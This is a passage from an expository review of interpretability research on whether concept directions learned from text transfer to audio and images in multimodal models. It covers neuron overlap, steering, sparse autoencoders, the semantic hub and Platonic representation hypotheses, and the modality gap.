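Label matching accounted for little of the variation in cosine similarity between whole activation vectors, but for 9% to 92% of the variation in neuron overlap. The table gives both percentages, with cosine similarity first.

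| Model | Animals | Emotion | Gender | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.7 / 70.1 | 0.9 / 25.0 | 0.2 / 76.0 | 0.2 / 55.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 9.7 / 67.1 | 1.1 / 45.5 | <0.1 / 68.6 | 0.4 / 59.3 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.1 / 9.2 | 1.6 / 52.0 | 1.9 / 91.7 | 0.1 / 9.7 |

Matching can account for a high percentage of the variation even when the lists overlap little. For gender in DeSTA2.5-Audio, it accounts for 91.7% of the variation, but the overlap is only 0.13.

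Lin and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity hides the alignment because most neurons are unrelated to the label. This matters for the semantic hub hypothesis, the idea that models process all kinds of input in one shared space, because earlier evidence for it in audio relied on cosine similarity. But unlike the cosines, their neuron scores subtract the average over the other labels as well as using fewer neurons, so some of the improvement may come from the subtraction. Computing the cosines after the same subtraction would help to separate the two effects.

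### Steering what a model hears

To steer a model towards a target label, Lin and colleagues changed the activation h of each neuron shared by the target's two lists:

h′ = h + λ(t − r)

Here t is the neuron's average activation on sentences about the target, and r is its average on sentences about the label of the recording being played. The strength λ ranged from 0.5 to 5. The test inputs also included silence and noise, for which r was computed from sentences describing silence or noise.

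The 72 tests covered 24 labels in each of three models. In 42 tests, steering made the model choose the target label significantly more often than steering five random sets of the same number of neurons did. Steering succeeded by this measure for 18 labels in Qwen2.5-Omni, 17 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 7 in DeSTA2.5-Audio. It worked most often for emotions (13 of 15 tests), followed by languages (14 of 24), genders (3 of 6) and animal sounds (12 of 27).

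Each random set had as many neurons as the shared set, but the overall change to its neurons was probably smaller. The shared neurons are among those whose activations on text are most distinctive for the target, so t − r is usually larger for them than for random neurons. A stronger control would scale up the changes to the random neurons until the overall change was the same size for both sets.

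The vectors don't come from text alone either. Text determines how far each neuron moves, but the researchers needed labelled recordings to choose which neurons to move. A closer test of whether a text-only direction transfers would be to steer all the neurons on the text list, or to choose among them without recordings.

This method made Qwen2.5-Omni report a "happy" speaker for every silent recording. At the highest strength, it did so even when the researchers steered only the audio positions, while random sets produced that answer for at most 30% of them. So a change calculated from sentences about happiness can determine what the model reports about a recording, even one that contains no evidence of happiness.

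This doesn't show that the model represents a happy voice in the same way as a sentence about happiness. Steering could act like an extra word in the prompt, as it could when the "red" direction is added to a picture. To test this, researchers could steer only one of two speakers in a recording and ask the model about each, as in the test with two coloured patches. The silence result also doesn't show whether the model uses these neurons when it recognises real happiness.

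To test that, Lin and colleagues set shared neurons to zero. They combined the neurons for all labels in a task and used progressively longer lists to switch off more of them. They then recorded when accuracy fell by more than 10% of its original value and stayed down.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, accuracy on emotion recognition declined at 1,618 neurons, but accuracy on the other three tasks declined only at 71,812. The target task declined first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One of these 10, gender in Audio Flamingo 3, is uncertain because the result held in only 39% of repeated samples of the test data.

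Recognition of these attributes therefore seems to depend on neurons that also respond to text about them. But the sets that caused clear damage were much larger than those in the overlap measurements. About 30 neurons in each list of 100 were shared, so the five emotions would give at most about 150 shared neurons. Part of the damage also came from changing neurons at the words of the question. When the researchers changed them only at audio positions, emotion recognition declined only with the set of 12,804 neurons.

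The neurons don't simply detect the label word. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Lin and colleagues replaced the emotion words in the sentences with synonyms, such as "furious" for "angry". They found many of the same neurons, and switching them off did nearly as much damage.

For some tasks, it is harder to rule out that the words in the recordings explain the results. A spoken language can't be separated from its words, and some of the emotion recordings come from the television series *Friends*, where the dialogue may hint at the emotion. This is less of a problem for animal sounds and gender, but steering worked less consistently on them.

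### Weaker results with a frozen language model

DeSTA2.5-Audio is the best test of what text training alone can provide because its language model is frozen, but it gave the weakest results. Steering worked for only 2 of 9 animal sounds and 1 of 8 languages, and switching off shared neurons in these two tasks damaged the other tasks just as soon as it damaged these two.

Transcripts may explain the result for languages. Lin and colleagues found that at least 83% of the transcripts in that task revealed the correct language, so the model could answer without using the sound. Transcripts can't explain the result for animals, because 94% of those recordings produced an empty transcript. The frozen weights could be responsible, but DeSTA2.5-Audio also uses a different language model from the other two, and three models aren't enough to separate these causes.

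Some transfer occurred in DeSTA2.5-Audio. Steering worked for four of its five emotions. Gender recognition declined after the researchers switched off 317 neurons, compared with 93,948 for the other tasks. The adapter must have learned to map emotion and gender onto neurons already in the language model.

### A dictionary from a text-to-speech model

In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) studied CosyVoice3, which turns written text into speech. It uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to generate 25 speech tokens per second. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features at several of the language model's layers, using about 250 million text and speech tokens. The features therefore aren't text-only directions, but the dictionaries can show whether text and speech activate the same features.

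For each feature, they found the 20 positions where it was most active. They called it an audio feature if at least 80% of these were speech tokens, a text feature if at most 20% were, and a mixed feature otherwise. The table shows how the proportion of each type changed with depth.

| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
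| 23 | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Mixed features were most common at layer 12, where they made up 47.3%. Koriagin and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model combines text and speech in its early and middle layers, then mainly processes the sound it is about to produce.

The categories depend partly on the number of tokens of each kind. Ten seconds of speech takes 250 speech tokens but perhaps 35 text tokens, so in a sequence of only those tokens, a feature active at random would usually count as an audio feature. The reversal at layer 23 is also uncertain, because the sequences from that layer were much shorter and contained mostly text positions.

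A mixed feature does not necessarily represent the same thing in text and speech. Koriagin and colleagues had Gemini describe each feature, then pick out other examples that matched the description. At layer 20, the AUROC was 0.92 for text features, 0.65 for audio features and 0.56 for mixed ones, so most descriptions of mixed features were of little use for predicting when the features would be active. These scores could be too high because the same model did both steps.

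A few mixed features were clearer. One was active on the word "middle" in both writing and speech, and another on stutters in both. But the sound of laughter activated an audio feature, while written laughter markers activated text features, so the dictionary had no single feature for both, at least at this layer.

The researchers also steered the generated speech at layer 20. One feature raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79, as measured by a separate classifier. Others changed the speaker's apparent gender or the speed of the speech. These effects aren't evidence of transfer from text, because the dictionary had already learned from speech.

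### The missing test with text-only dictionaries

No one seems to have published a test of a text-only dictionary on audio. *AR&D* (2026) trains its dictionary on an audio language model's own activations, and *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains dictionaries on the outputs of audio encoders. Peng and Nuchged trained theirs on activations from speech. There is therefore less evidence for audio than for images, where Venhoff and colleagues applied text-trained dictionaries to a frozen language model as it processed thousands of pictures.

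DeSTA2.5-Audio would allow a similar experiment. Llama Scope provides text-trained dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. DeSTA2.5-Audio uses the instruction-tuned version, but Venhoff and colleagues worked with the same kind of mismatch in Gemma. One could run the dictionaries at the audio positions on the animal sounds with empty transcripts, and check whether features for "dog" respond more to barking than to other animal sounds.

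## Why a text direction might respond at all

Many directions fitted only to sentences also respond to photographs or recordings, and it is not obvious why. There are four main explanations. The adapter's training may force image vectors into a form the language model can use, or the language model's own layers may turn them into something like text. The model may instead handle every kind of input in one shared space, or networks trained on text and networks trained on images may learn to represent the world in similar ways. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, but they have different implications for concepts that nobody has tested.

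### Training pressure on the adapter

When the language model is frozen, an adapter can improve the captions only by supplying vectors that make the frozen layers produce the right words. On this account, those vectors must be ones the model can already use, so text directions will respond to them to some degree.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple version of this design, called LiMBeR, in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They connected a frozen image encoder to GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, through a single linear map trained on captioned images. They compared encoders whose training involved different amounts of language. The table shows how closely the captions matched human ones on COCO (the CIDEr-D score, which rewards shared informative words) and how often captions of animal photographs named the right animal.

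| Image encoder | Encoder's training | Caption score | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NFRN50 | Images with category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 13% |
| NFRN50 with random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |

The adapter for the random encoder had the same training objective as the others but achieved almost nothing. The training objective is therefore not enough by itself, and the encoder also has to supply information about the picture in a form that a linear map can pass on.

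Exposure to language explains the ranking better than the number of image vectors does. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT that had also learned to classify images, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The number of vectors doesn't match the ranking, because BEIT supplied 196 per picture and NFRN50 only two.

Broad visual properties carried over from BEIT even when a caption named the wrong animal. That animal shared on average 62% of the right one's listed properties, such as stripes or claws, compared with 59% for CLIP's mistakes. This was little help with questions about pictures, though. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% correctly with BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no picture.

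Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and image models learn concept spaces with a similar structure, but a linear map can succeed without much similarity. BEIT's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, and a linear map can send up to 1,024 linearly independent vectors to any targets. If the 50 animals in the test had linearly independent directions in the encoder, the map could send each one to the matching text direction even if the two networks arranged the animals quite differently. Success on a limited set of concepts therefore shows mainly that the encoder separates them linearly.

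Training pressure also doesn't guarantee vectors that resemble text, because it rewards correct answers. The frozen Llama model that Kravets and colleagues tested could answer many questions about pictures even though its image activations never came to fit the text dictionary.

One could test this explanation by removing every caption that mentions zebras from the adapter's training data, then applying the text direction for "zebra" to photographs. If training pressure is the whole explanation, that direction should separate zebras from other animals no better than the direction for a similar animal that remains in the captions, such as "horse", does. The image encoder would have to be one trained without captions, such as BEIT, because CLIP has already learned from captions about zebras.

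### Translation inside the network

The adapter may do only part of the conversion from picture to words. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) investigated where this conversion happens in LiMBeR's combination of BEIT, an image encoder that had never processed text, and GPT-J, a language model that had never processed images.

Researchers took the vectors that an adapter produced for GPT-J from 1,000 COCO photographs. For each vector, they found the five nearest tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary and used CLIP to score how well those tokens fitted the picture. The average score was 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 23.62 for the captions GPT-J wrote. So the adapter did not turn a picture of a horse, for example, into a vector near the embedding of "horse".

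Next they looked for the neurons in GPT-J's feed-forward blocks that contributed most to the caption. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the logit of the caption's first noun with respect to that activation, and took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each image. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, so the researchers could use the model's output matrix to see which words that vector promotes. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and promoted words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". About half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable English words, and these words fitted the pictures better than words from neurons selected for other pictures did. Most of the top neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28.

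Setting 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons to zero, about 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the noun by 80% on average. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers had little effect. This contrast is partly due to how Schwettmann and colleagues chose the neurons, since the score estimates each neuron's effect on that noun. The tests used only pictures as input, so they show that the neurons promote words about horses, but not that the same neurons are active on sentences about horses.

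Venhoff and colleagues found that images align with text late in a frozen Gemma model, as one would expect if the layers translate images gradually. But image representations may already have a small component along a text direction at the first layer. That would be enough for discriminative transfer, and the nearest-token test could miss it.

If translation is responsible, a text direction should separate pictures poorly in the layers before the translating neurons and accurately in the layers after them. Switching those neurons off at the image positions should remove the separation in later layers. If the adapter already places the pictures along the text direction, the separation should mostly remain with those neurons off, because the residual stream carries it forward from the first layer.

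### A shared hub

Instead of translating pictures into text, a model could convert both into a common form specific to neither. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that language models learn one space in which inputs with similar meanings lie close together, whatever their language or modality. The name comes from a theory of the human brain that Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out in 2007. In that theory, regions for sight, hearing and other senses, the "spokes", feed a "hub" in the anterior temporal lobe that stores meaning independently of any sense.

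For the hypothesis to hold, an input x has to be closer to an input y of another type with the same meaning than to an unrelated input y′ of that type:

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(y′))

Here h is the activation at an intermediate layer and sim is usually cosine similarity. This condition is relative, so it can hold even if x is much closer to other inputs of its own type than to y.

The hypothesis also says that in models trained mostly on one kind of data, usually English text, the shared space should lie close to English words even when the input is something else. When Llama 3 processed Chinese text, the logit lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 until layer 31. Baichuan-2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, showed the reverse when it processed English. BLOOM, whose training data had no dominant language,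 still had similar activations for translated sentences but favoured no language in its middle layers. This suggests that two languages can share a space without the model converting one into the other, which supports a hub over translation.

Wu and colleagues found similar patterns in arithmetic and code. The activations for "5+3" were closer to those for "two plus six" than to those for sums with a different result. After a comma in a Python list, the middle layers of Llama 2 gave "and" a higher probability than the token that came next.

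In LLaVA and Chameleon, activations for 1,000 COCO photographs were more similar to those for their matching captions than to those for mismatched ones. The same was true of sounds and their labels in the audio model SALMONN. In LLaVA's middle layers, the token nearest to a patch of pure colour was the name of that colour up to about 20% of the time.

Lin and colleagues point out that the audio evidence came from one model and from sounds other than speech. In their tests, whether the labels matched explained little of the variation in cosine similarity, so the higher similarity of matching pairs is evidence that a model shares some of its representation across modalities, but not that it shares most of it. In LLaVA, part of the similarity may also come from the CLIP encoder.

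Wu and colleagues' interventions are stronger evidence. In one, they changed Llama's calculation as well as its next token by adding a vector computed from number words in English sentences. Llama was about to complete "4=1+" with "3", and the vector made "2" more likely. At the best strength, the model wrote "2" and then "+1" in more than 90% of such cases, so the sum was still correct.

Researchers showed Chameleon pictures containing two colours and replaced the activations of one coloured area with a vector built from colour words, such as "green" minus "red". They counted a trial as successful only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one, to control for the vector biasing the whole answer towards one colour. At the best layer, more than 80% of 48 trials succeeded. The experiment with a "red" direction in PaliGemma2 lacked this control.

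However, the intervention completely replaced the picture's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. It shows that later layers can use a word's direction at an image position, but not that a red area in an ordinary picture produces activations along that direction.

The test with SALMONN required the model to infer from an animal's sound whether the animal was a mammal. Adding the vector difference between the words for two animals at layer 13 moved the answer towards the correct one for the new animal, although neither "yes" nor "no" was part of the vector.

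If text and images share a hub, directions should transfer about equally well both ways, and best in the middle layers. The results in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* only partly fit this prediction. In UniAR's middle layers, transferred vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images and 74% on text. Text vectors also worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models. But image vectors worked best on text in the early layers of UniAR and in the late layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, which is hard to explain if there is a single hub in the middle layers.

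### Convergence between separate models

The semantic hub hypothesis is about representations inside a single model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim about models trained separately. It argues that text and images are different views of the same world, so networks that learn from either will represent it more similarly as they become more capable. If so, an adapter can easily connect an encoder to a language model, because the two already organise concepts in similar ways.

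Their main measure takes a set of pictures with captions. For each pair i, it finds the k pictures whose vectors are nearest to picture i in the image model, and the k captions whose vectors are nearest to caption i in the language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all pairs:

alignment = average over i of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

A score of 1 means that every item has the same neighbours in both models. The models don't need to have the same number of dimensions or use the same axes. With k = 10 and 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models were better aligned with image models.

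*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways such scores can rise without any real similarity. Some measures compare all items at once, and their chance level rises with the number of dimensions, so wider models look more aligned. Researchers also usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by luck.

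To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then recalculated the best score over all layers. Repeating this many times gave the range of scores that chance produces. If τ is a level that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 combinations of language and image models. The correlation between linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

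Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much even the shared neighbours show. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are roughly the closest 1%, so they may just be other pictures of the same broad kind. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the score for the image model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but the two models shared almost no close neighbours. For a photograph of a car, an image model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make of car. Pairs of models trained on the same modality didn't show this drop, so the larger collection isn't the only cause. Agreement was also stable when they let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow to 1% of the collection. They conclude that text and image models share coarse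 categories but not the finer structure within them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "local". The study connected all the items in each model's space by the shortest possible network of links without loops, then counted the links the two networks shared. This count reflects how the whole collection is connected, and it too increased with capability after the correction for chance. The agreement weakened when linked items also had to be at similar distances, and the trend flattened as this requirement became stricter.

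*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that studies in this debate use different criteria and reach conflicting conclusions about the same models. Their measurements are easier to reconcile. Text and image models partly agree on which things are alike, agree less on fine distinctions, and agree least on exact distances.

Even perfect convergence would not guarantee that a text direction responds to the same concept in pictures. Suppose a language model places a mouse, an elephant, a bicycle and a lorry at the corners of a rectangle, with animals on the left, vehicles on the right, small things at the bottom and large things at the top. An image model has the same rectangle, but turned by 90 degrees. All neighbours and distances are identical, yet the text direction for "vehicle" would sort the pictures by size. In a multimodal model, the adapter or further training has to rotate one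 space onto the other.

Convergence and training pressure therefore predict opposite results when zebra captions are missing. If the two spaces have the same structure, a map fitted to other concepts should send zebras to the right place, and the text direction should work on them without training on zebras. Because the agreement is mostly coarse, this should work better for telling animals from vehicles than zebras from horses.

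### From a response to one concept

People who find that a text direction responds to pictures often conclude that the model has a single concept, independent of modality. The argument has three premises:

1. The direction responds to pictures that contain the concept.
2. It responds because of the concept, not because of something that usually accompanies it.
3. The model uses this response to produce its output.

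The conclusion is that the model has one concept for both text and images. Its premises roughly correspond to discriminative transfer, the controls for matched images and wording, and causal transfer.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. A model's early layers could detect horses in pictures and use that detector to work out their size and position. Just before the model writes a caption, the detector could activate the text direction for "horse". All three premises would be true of this model, but it would have two linked representations of horses. The conclusion also requires showing that the model uses the text direction for whatever else it does with horses in pictures, not just for naming them.

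The mammal question comes close to such a test, because the model had to infer a fact about the animal instead of naming it. But it shows what happens when an experimenter inserts a word's direction. Removing a direction would be more informative. If removing the text direction for "dog" at the audio positions stopped the model from identifying a barking animal as a mammal, the model would be using that direction in its own reasoning about the sound.

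Training pressure is mainly a problem for the second premise. An adapter learns from whatever words appear in captions, so if captions of beach pictures often mention the sun, it may map beach pictures towards the direction for "sun". The same pressure makes the third premise more likely to hold, because training rewards vectors that affect the output.

When translation happens inside the network, the first premise applies only to the layers after it. The final step may also fail, because those layers may still use the original visual representation. In GPT-J, the neurons that turned pictures into words were mostly in the first half of the network, but Schwettmann and colleagues didn't test whether later layers still used the original visual information.

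Coarse convergence could undermine the second premise in a different way than training pressure does. A direction for "dog" may respond to furry animals in general, which would look like transfer until someone tested it on wolves and foxes. Coarse convergence also doesn't establish the third premise, because two spaces can have a similar structure without the model using that similarity.

A direction learned from text would also respond to images and sound if the model had a shared hub containing most of what it represents about a concept. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim, that matching inputs from different modalities share some content and later layers can use directions from either modality. Researchers have also found separate circuits for text and images, which is compatible with this weaker claim.

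### Whether transfer created by training counts

Even if every premise holds, the response may exist only because someone trained an adapter to produce it. One view is that this doesn't matter, because training creates every representation in a network, including the text concepts, and it would be odd to disqualify only the ones that connect modalities.

In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke a similar question, whether a person born blind who gained sight would recognise by sight an object known only by touch. In a 2011 study cited by Schwettmann and colleagues, people who gained sight through surgery could not match objects across the two senses at first, but learned to within days. Few people would say that someone who has learned this still has two separate concepts of a cube just because connecting sight and touch took practice.

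The other view is that transfer created by training belongs to the adapter, not to the language model. In Kravets and colleagues' experiments, text directions usually replaced an object when the adapter was trained to fit the text dictionary, but almost never with an ordinary adapter. Gemma's weights were the same in both cases, so the results can't show whether Gemma has one concept of a dog for both text and images.

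This objection holds against claims about the language model alone, but not against claims about the whole system. Regardless of how it came to do so, the system with the special adapter uses a direction that text also uses to process pictures of dogs, at least in the layers tested.

How transfer arose matters for predicting whether other concepts will transfer. If it came from a similarity that already existed between the two spaces, success with a varied sample of concepts would be a good reason to expect it for others. If it came from training on captions, it may extend only to what captions describe. Captions often mention dogs but rarely mention that a photograph is staged, so a text direction for "dog" that works on pictures would be little reason to trust one for "staged".

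## Where text and images stay apart inside the model

A direction learned from text can respond to pictures even if picture activations lie far from sentence activations. The response depends on how activations change when a concept is present, while the distance between the two sets may come mostly from other factors, including the network's random initial weights. Two circuits that share almost no components can also produce the same direction.

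### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, first described the modality gap. They took the vectors that CLIP computes for 5,000 photographs and their captions, and measured the distance between the two averages:

gap = ‖mean(x) − mean(y)‖

where x stands for the image vectors and y for the caption vectors. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. The gap was 0.82, and images and captions occupied completely separate regions. Similar models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences also had a gap.

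Part of the gap between text and image vectors exists before training. A deep network's vectors usually fill only a narrow cone. In an untrained image network, two vectors picked at random had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times with different random weights and ran the same data through each version, and every version produced a different cone. Two encoders therefore start apart even if they process the same kind of input, so a gap alone is not evidence that a model represents different content in text and images.

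Contrastive training then has little reason to close the gap. For image i, CLIP's loss is

−log [ exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) ]

where τ is a constant learned in training. The loss only compares the right caption with the other captions. If one adds the same vector c to every caption, each product rises by xᵢ · c, which cancels from the fraction. The matching loss for finding the right image doesn't change either, as long as the images don't vary along c. (CLIP's rescaling to length 1 makes this only approximately true.)

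Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) finds a gap even in an idealised simulation where image and text embeddings don't start in separate cones, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, such as too little training and an imbalance of information between images and captions. It also notes that two attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes made the model perform worse. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models still often have a pronounced gap.

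### Three relations between directions

A gap between text and images doesn't determine whether a text direction works on images. Suppose, for example, that activations have only two coordinates. The average happy sentence is at (1, 0) and the average sad one is at (−1, 0), so the text direction for happiness lies along the first coordinate. The images could relate to the sentences in three ways.

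| Relation to text | Happy image | Sad image | Readings on the text direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction, same region | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 and −1 |
| Parallel direction, separate region | (4, 10) | (2, 10) | 4 and 2 |
| Different direction, separate region | (3, 11) | (3, 9) | 3 and 3 |

If text and images share a region and a direction, a happiness probe trained on text works on images unchanged. If the directions are parallel but the regions are separate, the probe still ranks a happy image above a sad one, but the offset between the regions shifts both scores, so a threshold of 0 chosen on text could label both images happy.

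If the directions differ, the text probe can't distinguish the two images. The model may still connect the two directions, because a later layer can learn to treat the second coordinate of an image as it treats the first coordinate of a sentence. Someone with only text data could not discover that mapping. Most real pairs lie somewhere between parallel and perpendicular, and their cosine measures how closely they align.

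### Happy images, sad images and happy sentences

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* measures both position and direction. For each pole of a concept, Zeng and colleagues averaged UniAR's activations separately over the 100 sentences and 100 edited pictures they had used to make steering vectors. They then divided the distance between the average happy image and the average happy sentence by the distance between the average happy image and the average sad image. The table gives this ratio in the middle layers, along with the cosine between the text and image vectors.

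| Concept | Distance ratio | Cosine of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Red or blue | 17 | 0.60 |
| Happy or sad | 53 | 0.47 |
| Old or young | 25 | 0.31 |
| Dirty or clean | 10 | 0.20 |
| Chaotic or peaceful | 12 | 0.14 |
| Near or far | 7 | 0.03 |
| Large or small | 15 | −0.02 |
| Right or left | 40 | −0.02 |

On average, happy images were 53 times as far from happy sentences as from sad images. But the happy–sad vectors from text and images had a cosine of 0.47, compared with about ±0.03 expected by chance. UniAR therefore keeps text and images in separate regions here, but the happy–sad directions in those regions are partly parallel.

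The distance ratios probably exaggerate the separation between text and images. The happy and sad pictures were edits of the same scene, so most of their patches hardly differed, and averaging over all patches brought them even closer. But the sentences contributed only the activation at their last word, so some of the distance between a happy image and a happy sentence may come from comparing an average with a single position. The ratio also doesn't predict whether the directions agree. The near/far pair had the lowest ratio but almost no common direction.

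The separation between image and text activations also affects how they should be centred. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the image and text averages, which left the two modalities on opposite sides of zero. As a result, the cosine between the average happy image and the average happy sentence was −0.34. Removing the gap requires subtracting each modality's own average. The steering vectors do not need this correction, because each is a difference within one modality and any constant offset cancels.

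In Emu3.5, the text and image vectors were close to perpendicular for every concept except colour, where the cosine reached 0.24, compared with 0.51 in Liquid. Noise may explain a few of the low values, because the image vectors for "happy" and "sad" in these two models changed noticeably when the team computed them from different halves of the picture pairs.

A higher cosine went with better steering in some cases. When text vectors were applied to images, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.76 in UniAR but slightly negative in Emu3.5 and Liquid. As with size, steering near and far didn't require a high cosine. In UniAR's middle layers, these vectors steered well in both directions although they were nearly perpendicular.

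This can happen if a later layer responds to both vectors. Suppose the text vector is (1, 0), the image vector is (0, 1), and the layer responds to activations along (0.71, 0.71). Adding either vector raises the layer's response by 0.71, so both steer the model. But a probe along the text vector would not distinguish near from far in pictures, because their activations differ only in the second coordinate.

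### Dictionaries that split by modality

If text and images shared directions and regions, a sparse autoencoder trained on both should learn features that respond to both. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such dictionaries on the outputs of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which all place images and captions in one space. For each feature, they computed the share of its activation that came from images:

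image share = E_image(f) / (E_image(f) + E_text(f))

where E is the average activation strength over images or captions. Most features had a share near 0 or 1, and these accounted for almost all of the total activation. The split was not due to an imbalance in the training data. The most active features stayed much the same when the researchers varied the mix from five images per caption to five captions per image.

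Papadimitriou and colleagues nevertheless found that the directions of many of these features classified activations as image or text with near-chance accuracy. They attribute this to the way a sparse autoencoder keeps only the features with the highest readings active, so that a small difference between modalities can decide which inputs activate a feature.

For example, suppose the readings along a direction are normally distributed for both text and images, with an average half a standard deviation higher for text. The best threshold would identify the modality only 60% of the time. But a feature that fires only on readings at least four standard deviations above the text average would fire about nine times as often on text as on images. It would look like a text feature, even though readings along its direction only weakly distinguish text from images.

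They also looked for pairs of features that connect the modalities. Their bridge score for an image feature and a text feature is how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions, multiplied by the cosine between their directions. One feature often had high scores with several others. For instance, an image feature for surfboards was connected to a group of text features for related descriptions. A dictionary can therefore use different features for images and text even where the space has related directions for both.

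### One concept with two directions

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, propose that the split reflects a real difference in direction. In their model, an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same strengths z, but each modality has its own set of directions:

x = Φz

y = Ψz

The columns of Φ are the image directions φᵢ, and the columns of Ψ are the text directions ψᵢ. Each column has length 1, and most entries of z are zero.

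If there are n concepts and the dictionary has at least 2n entries, reconstruction is best when every φᵢ and every ψᵢ has its own entry, so "dog" has one entry for images and another for text. This holds as concepts become so rare that an input seldom contains more than one. A smaller dictionary has to merge some directions. It merges those that are close together, which may belong to different concepts.

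The cost of using a single entry for a concept depends on ρ, the cosine between φ and ψ. The best compromise lies halfway between them and leaves a fraction

(1 − ρ) / 2

of the squared length unexplained in each modality. The cost is zero for identical directions and one half for perpendicular ones.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues measured the angle in real models by training separate dictionaries on images and captions. For each of 65 object categories that appeared in at least 50 COCO images and 50 captions, they found the image feature and the text feature that best identified it. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the two directions was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Merging two directions at that angle would leave about 26% of the squared length unexplained.

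Training the two dictionaries separately could explain only part of the difference between image and text directions, because pairs of features from separate dictionaries for the same modality were closer together than image–text pairs. The image and text directions are still related. Projecting an image direction onto its matching text direction would preserve about half its length, whereas random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions would usually be almost perpendicular.

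They also prove that, under their model, any modality gap implies that at least one concept has different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes there is no constant offset between the modalities. If images were represented as x = Φz + c and captions as y = Φz, there would be a gap even though every concept had the same direction in both. The measured angles are therefore better evidence than the proof.

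### Whether the training method causes the split

A few months earlier, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) had argued in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* that part of the split comes from how researchers train the dictionary. They start with n matching pairs, where the two vectors in each pair have a positive inner product, and a split dictionary that represents each vector exactly with at most K active features. They prove that with n more entries and one more active feature allowed per vector, some dictionary gives every matching pair shared active features.

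The theorem shows that sparse, exact reconstruction doesn't force a dictionary to split. But it allows n extra entries, one for each pair in the data, and doesn't require them to represent general concepts. With a million pairs, each of the million extra entries might serve a single picture and its caption.

Their practical method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

where zᵢ and wᵢ are the strengths of feature i for an image and its caption. If a concept has strength 1 in both and uses two separate features, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. With one shared feature it is √2, or about 1.41, so training favours sharing. The method also hides the same random features from both members of a pair. On CLIP and on CLAP, a similar model for sound and text, it produced more features that respond to both modalities and fewer that never respond at all.

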